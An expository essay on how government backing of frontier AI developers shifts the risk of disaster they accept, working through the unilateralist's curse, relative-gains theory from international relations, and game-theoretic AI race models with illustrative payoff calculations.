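# Government-backed AI developers and relative geopolitical payoffs

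## What state backing is and why a developer's stakes matter

A frontier developer builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Two of the best known are OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. Some governments help these developers by giving them money, buying their products, finding them electricity or relaxing rules that would slow them down. This help is called state backing. Officials often defend it with a national-security framing, presenting AI development as a matter of their country's safety or power against a rival, which for American officials is usually China.

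Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how widely the idea of an AI race has spread in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most thinking tasks at least as well as the most competent people. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think such a race would be a mistake, and they doubt that China is determined to race yet. The rival might win anyway, the competition might end in war, or humanity might lose control of the AI systems. Losing control would be a shared catastrophe, meaning one that harms both the developer's country and its rival.

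State backing is often said to make developers more willing to run this risk, because a backed company stands to win more if things go well and lose less if they go badly. It could also have the opposite effect, because a government has a whole population to protect, and owning part of a developer or supplying its electricity gives the government more ways to make it slow down.

### The unilateralist's curse

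Developers could collectively take too much risk even if none had a selfish motive. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take some step alone. All of them want only the common good, but each has to estimate whether the step would serve it, and each estimate is a little off. If the step is harmful, most members will probably see that, but it will still happen if one member is optimistic enough to take it. In one example, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and releases them.

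The mathematics is short. Let V* be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each actor sees V* plus a random error and proceeds if the total is above zero. Let p be the chance that one actor proceeds wrongly. With N actors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one proceeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly going ahead with a dangerous system, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. If one developer's chance is 30% instead and the other four stay at 10%, the chance that all five hold back falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.7, or 46%, and the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 54%.

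These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. They also depend heavily on whether the developers' errors are independent. Developers who rely on the same safety tests may all make the same mistake, and if all five shared a single 10% chance of error, the chance that someone proceeds would be 10%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) grant in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the argument, that real actors are likely to have overlapping information. The true figure would then lie between those for independent errors and fully shared ones.

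Actors who know they are in this position can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate of the step's value before they act. In one case that Bostrom and colleagues work through, a single actor should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero, but two actors should each wait for an estimate of 0.54 standard deviations of the errors, and four actors for an estimate of 1. Actors can also leave the decision to a vote or to the law. National law does not help much when the actors are in different countries, because the government with the most favorable view of the step is the most likely to permit it, so governments are also among those deciding.

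Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument for the curse but points out that societies have built many defences against over-optimistic individuals. For example, a chemist who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the harm. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such defences are missing: with rare but extreme disasters, in areas with weak regulation, and with new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups.

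The model also assumes that everyone values the outcome alike and that its value does not depend on who brings it about. State backing may break this assumption. It rarely holds for competitors, because reaching a technology first often brings a larger payoff than reaching it second. A government that rewards its own developers for being first increases this first-mover advantage. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways self-interested actors can go wrong. An actor may overestimate what it would gain from the step, or it may estimate everything correctly and proceed anyway because the step benefits it while harming everyone else.

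The same arithmetic applies here. If a developer's errors follow a normal distribution and it starts with a 10% chance of proceeding wrongly, a private reward worth about three quarters of the standard deviation of those errors is enough to raise that chance to 30%. So the rise from 41% to 54% could come from a more optimistic view of the danger or from a reward, and an outsider who saw only the launch could not tell which. The two call for different remedies, because sharing the evidence may correct an optimistic view but does not change the reward.

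A government could instead impose a penalty of the same size. The developer's chance of proceeding would fall from 10% to about 2%, but the chance that at least one of the five developers proceeds would fall only from 41% to 36%, because the other four remain free to act. By this estimate, making one developer bolder raises the group's risk more than making one more careful lowers it.

### Gains, losses and the risk threshold

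An absolute gain is how much an actor benefits, regardless of how much others do. A relative gain is how much more it benefits than its rival. Suppose one policy brings a country 10 units of benefit and its rival 8, while another brings the country 6 and its rival 1. A government that cares only about absolute gains will choose the first policy, while one that cares only about relative gains will accept the smaller benefit of the second because it leads by 5 units instead of 2. Most governments presumably care about both, and the weight they give to relative gains can change how much danger they will accept.

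An actor's risk threshold is the highest probability of disaster at which it still prefers to advance. Suppose that a company values success at 10 and disaster at a loss of 90, and that holding back brings neither gain nor loss. If the probability of disaster is q, the company prefers to advance when 10 × (1 − q) is larger than 90 × q, which means when q is below 10%. If a government doubles the prize to 20, the threshold rises to about 18%. The threshold rises by the same amount if the prize stays at 10 and someone else absorbs half the loss. If the government instead imposes a penalty that doubles the loss to 180, the threshold falls to about 5%.

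This calculation depends on the ratio between what the developer may win and what it may lose, so it matters who bears the loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a related calculation for states, with the risk parameter set at 15%. Its "catastrophic threshold" is the point at which the possible loss from a superintelligence with the wrong aims outweighs the expected payoff of the race.

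In a shared catastrophe, each actor counts only part of the damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this with two players who both suffer if either causes ruin. A planner who cared about both would count both players' losses, while each player counts only its own, which is half the total. A developer bears some of its half whatever its government promises, because a state can pay a company's debts but cannot compensate people for a disaster that kills them.

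### The forms of state backing

Governments can back a developer in several ways, and many arrangements combine more than one.

- *Grants* are money that the developer does not repay. The programme that the U.S.-China commission proposed in 2024 would be an extreme version, with the state setting the goal as well.
- *Purchases* give a developer income and a reliable customer, as when a defence ministry pays for its analysts to use a company's model.
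- *Equity* makes the state a part-owner. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, passed on a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their shares to US public funds.
- *Chips and power* are the physical inputs. For the Wall Street Journal, Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026), in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*, reported that the US government controls the electricity for a planned 10-gigawatt data centre project in Ohio, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get it.
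- *Legal protection* spares a developer rules or lawsuits. The Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", which Rendall and colleagues criticise, is an example.
- *Pressure* is the use of favours, or the threat of losing them, to steer a developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives a possible opening for it: once a company withholds a model from general release as too dangerous, as happened with Mythos, it has accepted the main premise behind state control.

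Ownership was still a proposal in 2026. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Trump spoke warmly of it in June. By November 1 the argument had spread to bailouts, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026). A backstop is a promise, stated or merely expected, to cover a company's losses or debts, and a bailout is one way for a government to honour it. Companies can provide backstops too. In the Ohio project, the chip maker Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for OpenAI. Opponents of state involvement tend to group several of these measures together. For example, R Street Institute's *The United States must reject government control of artificial intelligence* rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns a company outright, and a "soft" kind that works through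 equity stakes and partnerships.

The differences between forms of state backing matter more for the risk threshold than what they have in common. A grant that the company keeps whatever happens doesn't increase the reward for launching a risky system, though it may be the reason the company has a system to launch. A contract reserved for the first company to launch does increase that reward. A backstop reduces the company's loss if the launch goes badly. Equity could encourage or discourage a risky launch, since the state gets a share of the profits and perhaps also a vote on safety.

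### Company, state and political leader

At least three decision-makers are involved, and their payoffs differ. Writing that "America" wants to win makes it easy to assume that an American company wants the same thing.

A company cares about revenue, survival and its position against other companies, including those in its own country. It may welcome a state shareholder for reasons that have little to do with geopolitics. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A state, if it acts for its citizens, must also consider benefits and harms that don't appear in a company's accounts. It may gain little when one domestic company beats another, and it has a stake in preventing accidents that harm people who own no shares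 in the company.

The political leader is another separate decision-maker. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli show how much a leader's own stakes can matter when countries decide whether to fight. They define political bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of the costs. A leader who would take 2% of the gains and bear 1% of the costs has a bias of 2, and a leader whose interests match the country's has a bias of 1.

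In one version of their model, a country's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth. If two countries are equally rich and cannot buy each other off, a leader with a bias of 1 never wants war, while a leader with a bias of 2 wants it whenever the fraction of wealth that the war destroys is less than half the fraction that the winner takes from the loser. Only the leader's bias differs between the two cases. The bias can also fall below 1, for example when a leader expects to lose office after a defeat and so gives the costs extra weight.

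Jackson and Morelli wrote about war, but the analogy to AI seems fair. A president may enjoy the credit for a national triumph in AI while most of the harm from a failure falls on others or arrives after the next election. The president may also fear the blame for a visible accident more than the public fears the accident. Which motive is stronger probably varies by leader, and the leader's preferences need not match those of the company that receives the help.

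### What different kinds of evidence can show

A payoff calculation like the one above shows the direction of a change's effect and how large the change would have to be to alter a decision, but the numbers must come from elsewhere. Models of races also account for how each side responds to the other, but they depend just as much on the preferences their builders assume. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), for instance, treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it believed the other would. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever the other does. The two models support different policies because they make different assumptions about how bad the states think the race would be.

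Experiments and surveys can test such preferences in real people, within limits. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. A leader who has played unsafe moves may lose everything at the end, while the company behind keeps what it earned along the way. Such a game can show how far players will gamble with their own winnings, but it can show little about how they would treat a shared catastrophe, because the leader's loss doesn't harm its rival.

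Budgets, contracts and laws show what governments have given and on what conditions, but seldom why a company accepted. Developers' conduct is more direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret. If a backed company moves faster than others, the backing may be the cause, or the government may have picked a company that was already fast. Liability law and past industrial disasters show who paid when something went wrong, but only for losses that courts and treasuries could handle. No such record exists for a catastrophe that overwhelmed both countries, so any estimate of who would bear the loss has to rest on reasoning from smaller cases.

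## How concern for relative advantage changes the acceptable risk

The 10% risk threshold in the earlier example does not account for what anyone else wins or loses. A government that backs a developer to beat a rival also cares what the rival gets, so it may accept a different level of risk. International relations scholars found a way to describe this concern in the 1980s and 1990s, while debating why states so often fail to cooperate.

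### The dispute over relative gains

Kenneth Waltz, a leading figure in realism, assumed that states live in anarchy, with no authority above them, and want above all to survive. According to *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz deduced from this that states care greatly about the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals. In his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he wrote that when insecure states have a chance at mutual gain, they must ask "Who will gain more?" If the gain is split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

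Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, used this passage against liberal writers who thought international institutions could help states cooperate despite anarchy. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning they mainly want to avoid falling behind. In one of his examples, Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation during the 1950s and much of the 1960s, but came to accept it as it grew less worried about getting a satisfactory share of the gains alongside Sweden.

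Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V).

Here V is a state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and U is how much the state values the outcome. The relative-gains weight, k, measures how much the state cares about the gap between the two payoffs. If k is zero, only its own payoff matters. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives the example of a state that expects 25 from an agreement while its partner expects 60. With k at 0.7, the state values the agreement at 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25), or 0.5, which is barely above zero, so it should accept. Lieshout considered this a flaw, because Grieco had also written that a state will turn down an agreement if its partner gains more. He also objected that Grieco left out what happens if the state refuses. A state may accept an alliance that favours its partner if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

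Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that a concern for relative gains, if states have one, obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two. Suppose an agreement gives country A a payoff of 4 and country B a payoff of 6. If no other countries exist, A falls behind by 2. If country C is outside the agreement and gets nothing, A still falls 2 behind B but moves 4 ahead of C, a lead it would lose by refusing. People who describe AI as a contest between the United States and China are assuming the two-state case, in which relative gains matter most. That assumption may be right if no third country is close behind, and Snidal accepted that relative gains could still matter when a few states dominate.

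Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, noted that earlier writers had generally traced the dispute over absolute and relative gains to different assumptions about what states want. Powell instead changed the constraints that states face. A state that wants only to do well for itself will still worry about a rival's advantage if the rival could use it to attack. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this to how economists assume that a company maximises profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and explain its behaviour by its circumstances.

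In Powell's view, k needs an explanation, and a small calculation shows how it could arise. Suppose a country cares only about its own payoff, but each unit of its rival's lead adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an attack that would reduce the country's payoff by 50. Each unit of the lead then lowers its expected payoff by 0.5, so it behaves as if k were 0.5. If better defences halve the added chance of attack, k falls to 0.25, even though the country's goals haven't changed.

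Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these points in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco thought that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons to care about gaps. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had criticized.

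For AI, Powell's explanation seems the most useful of the three, because arguments for racing are largely about military force. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that well-known advocates speak of "robust military superiority" or "decisive economic and military advantage". If military force is the source of the concern, governments could reduce k by making an AI lead harder to use in an attack.

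### The threshold for a single decider

The numbers in this example are illustrations and do not describe any real government. Success brings 10 to one's own country and 2 to the rival. Disaster costs each of them 90, and holding back leaves both at 0. For now, the rival has no programme of its own. Grieco's formula then gives

- success: U = 10 − k(2 − 10) = 10 + 8k
- disaster: U = −90 − k(−90 + 90) = −90.

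If q is the probability of disaster, the actor prefers to advance when (1 − q)(10 + 8k) is greater than 90q. Its risk threshold is therefore

q* = (10 + 8k) / (100 + 8k).

With k at 0, the threshold is 10%, as before. With k at 1, a unit of lead counts as much as a unit of one's own payoff, and the threshold is 18/108, or 16.7%. If success lowers the rival's payoff by 10 instead of raising it by 2, the lead grows from 8 to 20. The threshold then rises to 30/120, or 25%, with k at 1, but stays at 10% with k at 0.

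The threshold rises with k because both countries lose 90 in a disaster, which leaves no gap between them for k to multiply. Raising k therefore makes success more attractive but disaster no worse. The threshold is 50% when k is 10 and 90% when k is 100. An actor that cared only about the gap would compare a lead of 8 with a gap of 0, and would advance at any risk of disaster below 100%.

Waltz's states would not accept a 90% chance of destruction to gain a lead, because they want the lead in order to survive. In another passage that Grieco quotes, Waltz calls security "the highest end" under anarchy and says that states can safely pursue other goals only if their survival is assured. A fixed k may be a fair approximation for trade or ordinary military spending, but very high values make little sense when the country itself could be destroyed.

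Grieco's account of states suggests a further correction to the formula, which gives equal weight to being ahead and being behind. He wrote that some states may enjoy being ahead, but that all of them fear being behind. If k applied only when the rival was ahead, the threshold in this example would stay at 10% for every k, because the rival is never ahead. A purely defensive state with no active rival therefore has no extra reason to gamble, and officials who cite the fear of falling behind need to show that someone else is likely to advance.

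The acceptable risk also depends on who suffers from the disaster. Suppose an accident does 90 of harm to the developer's country and none to the rival. With k at 1, the disaster counts as −90 − 90, or −180, and the threshold falls to 18/198, or 9.1%, so concern for relative advantage makes the actor slightly more careful. If the rival suffers 18 of harm, k has no effect on the threshold, because 18 is a fifth of 90, just as the rival's gain of 2 from success is a fifth of 10. If the rival suffers a larger share, a higher k raises the threshold. A government could therefore be cautious about a failure that would cripple its own power grid and still be reckless about one that would ruin both countries.

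How success would affect the rival is also uncertain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* discusses the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner's view that when states bargain over something important enough to fight for, more for one means less for the other. That would favour the version in which the rival loses 10 from success. But AI could also produce medicines or cheaper energy that both countries would use, in which case the assumed gain of 2 for the rival may be too low. With k at 1, a rival gain of 8 would lower the threshold to 12/102, or 11.8%.

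Mateusz doubts that a lead in AI would let the United States impose its will on China. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the political results it wanted. If success were worth only 5 to one's own country and 2 to the rival, the thresholds would be 5.3% with k at 0 and 8.2% with k at 1, both below the original 10%.

Mateusz also notes that an arms race can leave both sides worse off while one of them gains power over the other. Suppose "success" lowers one's own country's payoff by 2 and the rival's by 10. An actor with k = 0 would refuse to pursue it even with no risk of disaster. An actor with k = 1 values the outcome at −2 + 8 = 6 and would accept up to a 6.3% risk of disaster to get it.

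### A rival who may advance anyway

So far, holding back has been safe. Advocates of racing usually deny this, because they expect the rival to build the system if their own country does not. Suppose the rival will advance with a 10% risk of disaster, and that if it succeeds it gets 10 and one's own country gets 2. Holding back is then worth

0.9 × (2 − 8k) + 0.1 × (−90) = −7.2 − 7.2k.

Suppose also that one's own advance replaces the rival's, so that only one system is ever built. The threshold becomes

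q* = (17.2 + 15.2k) / (100 + 8k),

which is 17.2% with k at 0 and 30% with k at 1. So the rival raises the threshold even for an actor that does not care about the gap, because holding back no longer avoids the danger. Grieco's defensive state, which ignored k when it had no rival, now reaches 24.4% with k at 1.

These figures also depend on how likely the actor thinks the rival is to advance. If it puts the chance at only 50%, the thresholds are 13.6% and 23.3%. If k is above 11.5, the formula implies that the actor prefers certain disaster to letting the rival go ahead, because a disaster would leave the two countries level. This is another sign that a large fixed k cannot describe a state that wants to survive.

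The most doubtful assumption is that one advance replaces the other. It could hold if the country that finishes first can stop its rival or persuade it that a second system is pointless. Otherwise, the rival may continue. Suppose that it does, that each system has its own independent risk of disaster, and that the home country still finishes first and gets the larger prize. The home country then faces the rival's 10% risk whether or not it advances, so that risk no longer counts in favour of advancing. With k at 0, the expected payoff from advancing is 10 − 100q, compared with 2 for letting the rival win, so the threshold is 8%. With k at 1, the threshold is 22.2%. If each country is equally likely to finish first, the thresholds fall to 4.2% and 12.5%.

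Advancing could also provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. Mateusz gives the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since American nuclear weapons led the Soviet Union to build its own. He judged in early 2025 that AI was one of many priorities for China's leaders, who seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in world domination. An American crash programme might then start a race that its supporters thought was already under way. In that case, no level of risk is acceptable to an actor with k = 0, even if it is sure to be first, because the rival's system alone brings an expected loss of 9, which cancels the expected gain of 9 from the prize.

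| What the rival does | Threshold with k = 0 | Threshold with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back in any case | 10% | 16.7% |
| Advances only if one's own country holds back | 17.2% | 30% |
| Advances in any case, but finishes second | 8% | 22.2% |
| Advances in any case, with an equal chance of finishing first | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Advances only if provoked, and finishes second | 0% | 7.4% |
| Advances only if provoked, with an equal chance of finishing first | never advance | never advance |

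The thresholds in the table vary more with the rival's expected reaction than with k. Even an actor that cares a great deal about the gap should hold back if it expects to provoke an equal rival, while one that doesn't care about the gap at all should accept a risk of 17.2% if it expects to replace a dangerous rival.

Countries that hold back may still have to spend on precautions, even if nobody advances. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that decide how much to arm and whether to attack. Arming to deter the other side makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for the weapons, which can lead to more arming. If both countries spent 5 on such precautions while holding back, the thresholds when the rival does not advance would rise from 10% to 15% with k at 0, and from 16.7% to 21.3% with k at 1. An agreement that reduced the need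 for these precautions would lower the thresholds.

Sharing the prize would also help. Grieco mentions that Sweden drew Norway towards a proposed Nordic economic union partly by offering most of the money for a development bank. If each country could promise that both would receive 10 whoever succeeded, neither a success nor a disaster would leave a gap between them. The threshold would return to 10% for every k, even with a rival ready to advance at 10% risk. Such a promise would be hard to believe, however, because no authority above the two countries could enforce it.

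All these calculations value a gamble at its average payoff, but real governments may not. Lieshout assumes that states generally avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. A government that believes it is losing the race might therefore accept more risk than the thresholds in the table, and one that feels comfortably ahead might accept less. If so, telling officials that their country has fallen behind could raise the risk they accept even if their k stays the same.

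### Who bears the loss

A company making the same decision may have much less to lose than its country. Suppose it would gain 10 from success but could lose no more than 20, because its shareholders can lose only what they invested. It accepts a risk of up to 10/(10 + 20), or 33%. If the government guarantees half of the loss, the company stands to lose only 10 and accepts up to 50%. A state that counts the full national loss of 90 and has k at 0 accepts up to 10%. The guarantee shifts 10 of the loss from the company to the taxpayer, but the national loss is still 90.

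This comparison assumes that the company captures the whole gain of 10, but customers and competitors usually get part of the benefit from a new technology. If the company kept only 4, its threshold without a guarantee would be 4/24, or 16.7%. A company that takes the whole gain and bears 20 of the 90 in losses has what Jackson and Morelli call a political bias of 4.5, which the guarantee doubles to 9. Without the guarantee, the company would be more careful than the state if its share of the gain were below 22%.

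The cap on losses is also less plausible for the worst disasters, because limited liability protects a shareholder's savings but not the shareholder's life. If the company's leaders add 70 for the harm to themselves and their families, the total loss is 90 and the threshold returns to 10%. The same guarantee then raises it only to 10/90, or 11.1%. A guarantee should therefore raise the threshold most for ordinary commercial risks, such as lawsuits, failed data centres and serious but limited accidents. It should raise the threshold little for an extinction risk that the company's leaders take seriously. If they don't take it seriously, the commercial figures of 33% and 50% better describe how they will behave.

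Lieshout argues that the more an actor is shielded from the results of its mistakes, the more likely it is to keep making them. He was writing about states in a friendly environment, but a company with a standing guarantee is in much the same position. A company that has to pay for its small accidents has a reason to find out what caused them before it builds something larger.

A government's concern for relative advantage can also raise the risk a company will accept, even if the company's managers do not care about China at all. When k is 1, the government values the lead of 8 as much as 8 of its own payoff. If it offers the company a contract worth 8 for succeeding, the company's prize rises from 10 to 18 and its threshold from 33% to 47%. Adding the guarantee raises the threshold to 64%.

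The state is not always the safer decider. With k at 1 and a rival ready to advance at 10% risk, a state that expects to replace the rival accepts a 30% risk, close to the 33% that the company accepts without a guarantee. Moving the decision from the company to the state greatly reduces the acceptable risk if the state cares mainly about its own population, but only slightly if it cares as much about the lead and believes the rival will not wait.

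### Merging several deciders into one

A state can also reduce the number of deciders by merging developers or by requiring its permission before any of them launches a dangerous system. This weakens the unilateralist's curse because one judgment replaces several separate ones. In the earlier example, five independent developers had a combined 41% chance of a wrong launch. Replacing them with a single decider who has a 30% chance lowers the total risk to 30%, even though that decider is three times as likely to launch wrongly as any one of the five. A single decider reduces the risk as long as its chance of error is below 41%.

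Backing the five developers separately has the opposite effect. If rewards for winning raised each developer's chance of launching wrongly to 30%, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The same desire to beat a rival could therefore produce a 30% or an 83% chance of a wrong launch, depending on whether the government concentrates the decision or rewards each developer separately.

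A merged decider could do better still by averaging the five teams' independent estimates, so that many of their errors cancel out. With the same normal distribution of errors as before, its chance of wrongly going ahead would be about 0.2%. With the private reward that raises a lone developer's chance from 10% to 30%, it would be about 12%. To get this benefit, the state would have to listen to all five teams, including those that advise against launching. A project led by the most optimistic team would lose most of that benefit.

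The argument is weaker if the five developers already tend to make the same mistakes. If they shared all their errors, merging them into one decider at 30% would triple the risk from 10%. If they sometimes judge as one and otherwise judge independently, the merger lowers the risk only when they judge as one less than about 35% of the time. With only three independent developers at 10%, the combined risk is 27%, so replacing them with one at 30% raises the risk slightly.

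No government can merge developers in another country. Suppose that three of the five developers are American and two are Chinese, and that Washington merges its three into one with a 30% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one of the three remaining developers wrongly goes ahead is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.9², or 43%, a little above the original 41%. If the merged developer's chance were 20%, the overall chance would be 35%. A national merger can therefore still help, but only if the merged developer is not much bolder than the companies it replaces.

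China might also see the merger as the start of a national race. Suppose that raised each Chinese developer's chance of wrongly going ahead from 10% to 20%. If the American project's chance were 30%, the total risk would reach 55%. Even if the American project's chance were only 20%, the total would be 49%, higher than before the merger.

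## What models of races between states predict

The thresholds so far treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. Game-theoretic models let both sides choose and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. They can therefore test whether a large enough danger to everyone would frighten both sides into holding back. It does in some models but not in others, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether a country that holds back makes a disaster less likely.

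To make the models easier to compare, a country in several examples below gets a payoff of 100 if it wins the race safely and 40 if its rival wins safely. These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

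In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success, but do not analyze it.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.6) × 0.5, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. The leader still runs a 50% risk of disaster, because any extra safety would make overtaking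 worthwhile for the second team.

State backing can narrow or widen the gap between the teams. If a government gives the trailing team enough chips to halve the gap to 0.15, the leader's safety falls to 0.25. If another government instead helps the leader double the gap to 0.6, the leader can be fully safe.

In this model, a larger shared disaster deters the teams from cutting safety because it lowers e, the ratio of the loss from defeat to the loss from disaster. If a safe win is worth 100, a rival's win 40 and a disaster 0, then e is 60/100, or 0.6. If the disaster is worth −500 instead, e falls to 60/600, or 0.1. With two teams and μ at 1, the average risk of disaster then falls from 48% to 10%.

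A smaller prize for winning has a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to companies that promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every company values the donated money at 60% of what it would be worth in its own hands, the companies behave as if enmity were 37.5% lower. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

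### When a trailing country gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over time, in which two states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but is also the most likely to cause a disaster. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without danger, so waiting reduces the risk as long as the rival waits too.

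The published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes when a trailing state will use an unsafe technology. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and it is not far behind, it uses the technology despite the risk. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk because the trailing state can compete with technology it understands better. In the earlier model, helping the trailing side always made the leader less safe, but this result suggests that help may reduce the danger if the trailing state is desperate and already close.

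States can also be less willing to deploy a technology when it is more dangerous. In one of the draft's examples with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above 17%, the trailing state holds back until it catches up, and above about 20% the leader waits as well. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting and deploy.

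The severity of the disaster also matters, because enmity again measures how bad defeat is relative to disaster. In another example, cautious deployment carries a 1% risk of disaster and a 20% chance of ending the race. Under the draft's formula, both states can then wait for a safe technology when defeat is at most a tenth as bad as disaster. If a safe win is worth 100 and a rival's win is worth 40, disaster must be worth −500 or less.

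### Luck and information

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The competitor with the higher score usually wins, and a given lead makes winning more likely when the race's "decisiveness" is higher. A lead of 0.1 in the score gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 5, and 88% if it is 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

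Learning about a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because countries compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. In one of the paper's simulations, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the United States thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. In 1957, however, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they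 don't test it, because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

The paper also varies how bad a disaster would be for each state. Whatever the states know about each other, the race's expected safety rises or stays the same as the average harm from a disaster increases. However, a state that fears disaster will still lower its safety if its rival fears disaster less.

Safety falls further if the loser also runs dangerous tests. Suppose enmity is 0.9, both sides' precautions count equally towards the final risk, and neither state knows its own capabilities or its rival's. Each may then choose up to 45% less safety than when only the winner's precautions count, because part of the benefit of its caution would go to its rival if the rival won.

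### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, offer a simpler model, published by the research organisation RAND. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence first. The model has four quantities:

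- A is the payoff to the country that gets there first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries pay if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

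One can think of c as an added probability of disaster multiplied by the damage, so a c of 12 could stand for an extra 2% chance of losing 600. With A at 100, B at 40 and x at 0.3, a country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Own country keeps the baseline pace | 70 | 58 − c |
| Own country accelerates | 82 − c | 70 − c |

If the rival keeps the baseline pace, accelerating adds 12 to the country's expected prize but costs it c. In general, the country prefers to accelerate when

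(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

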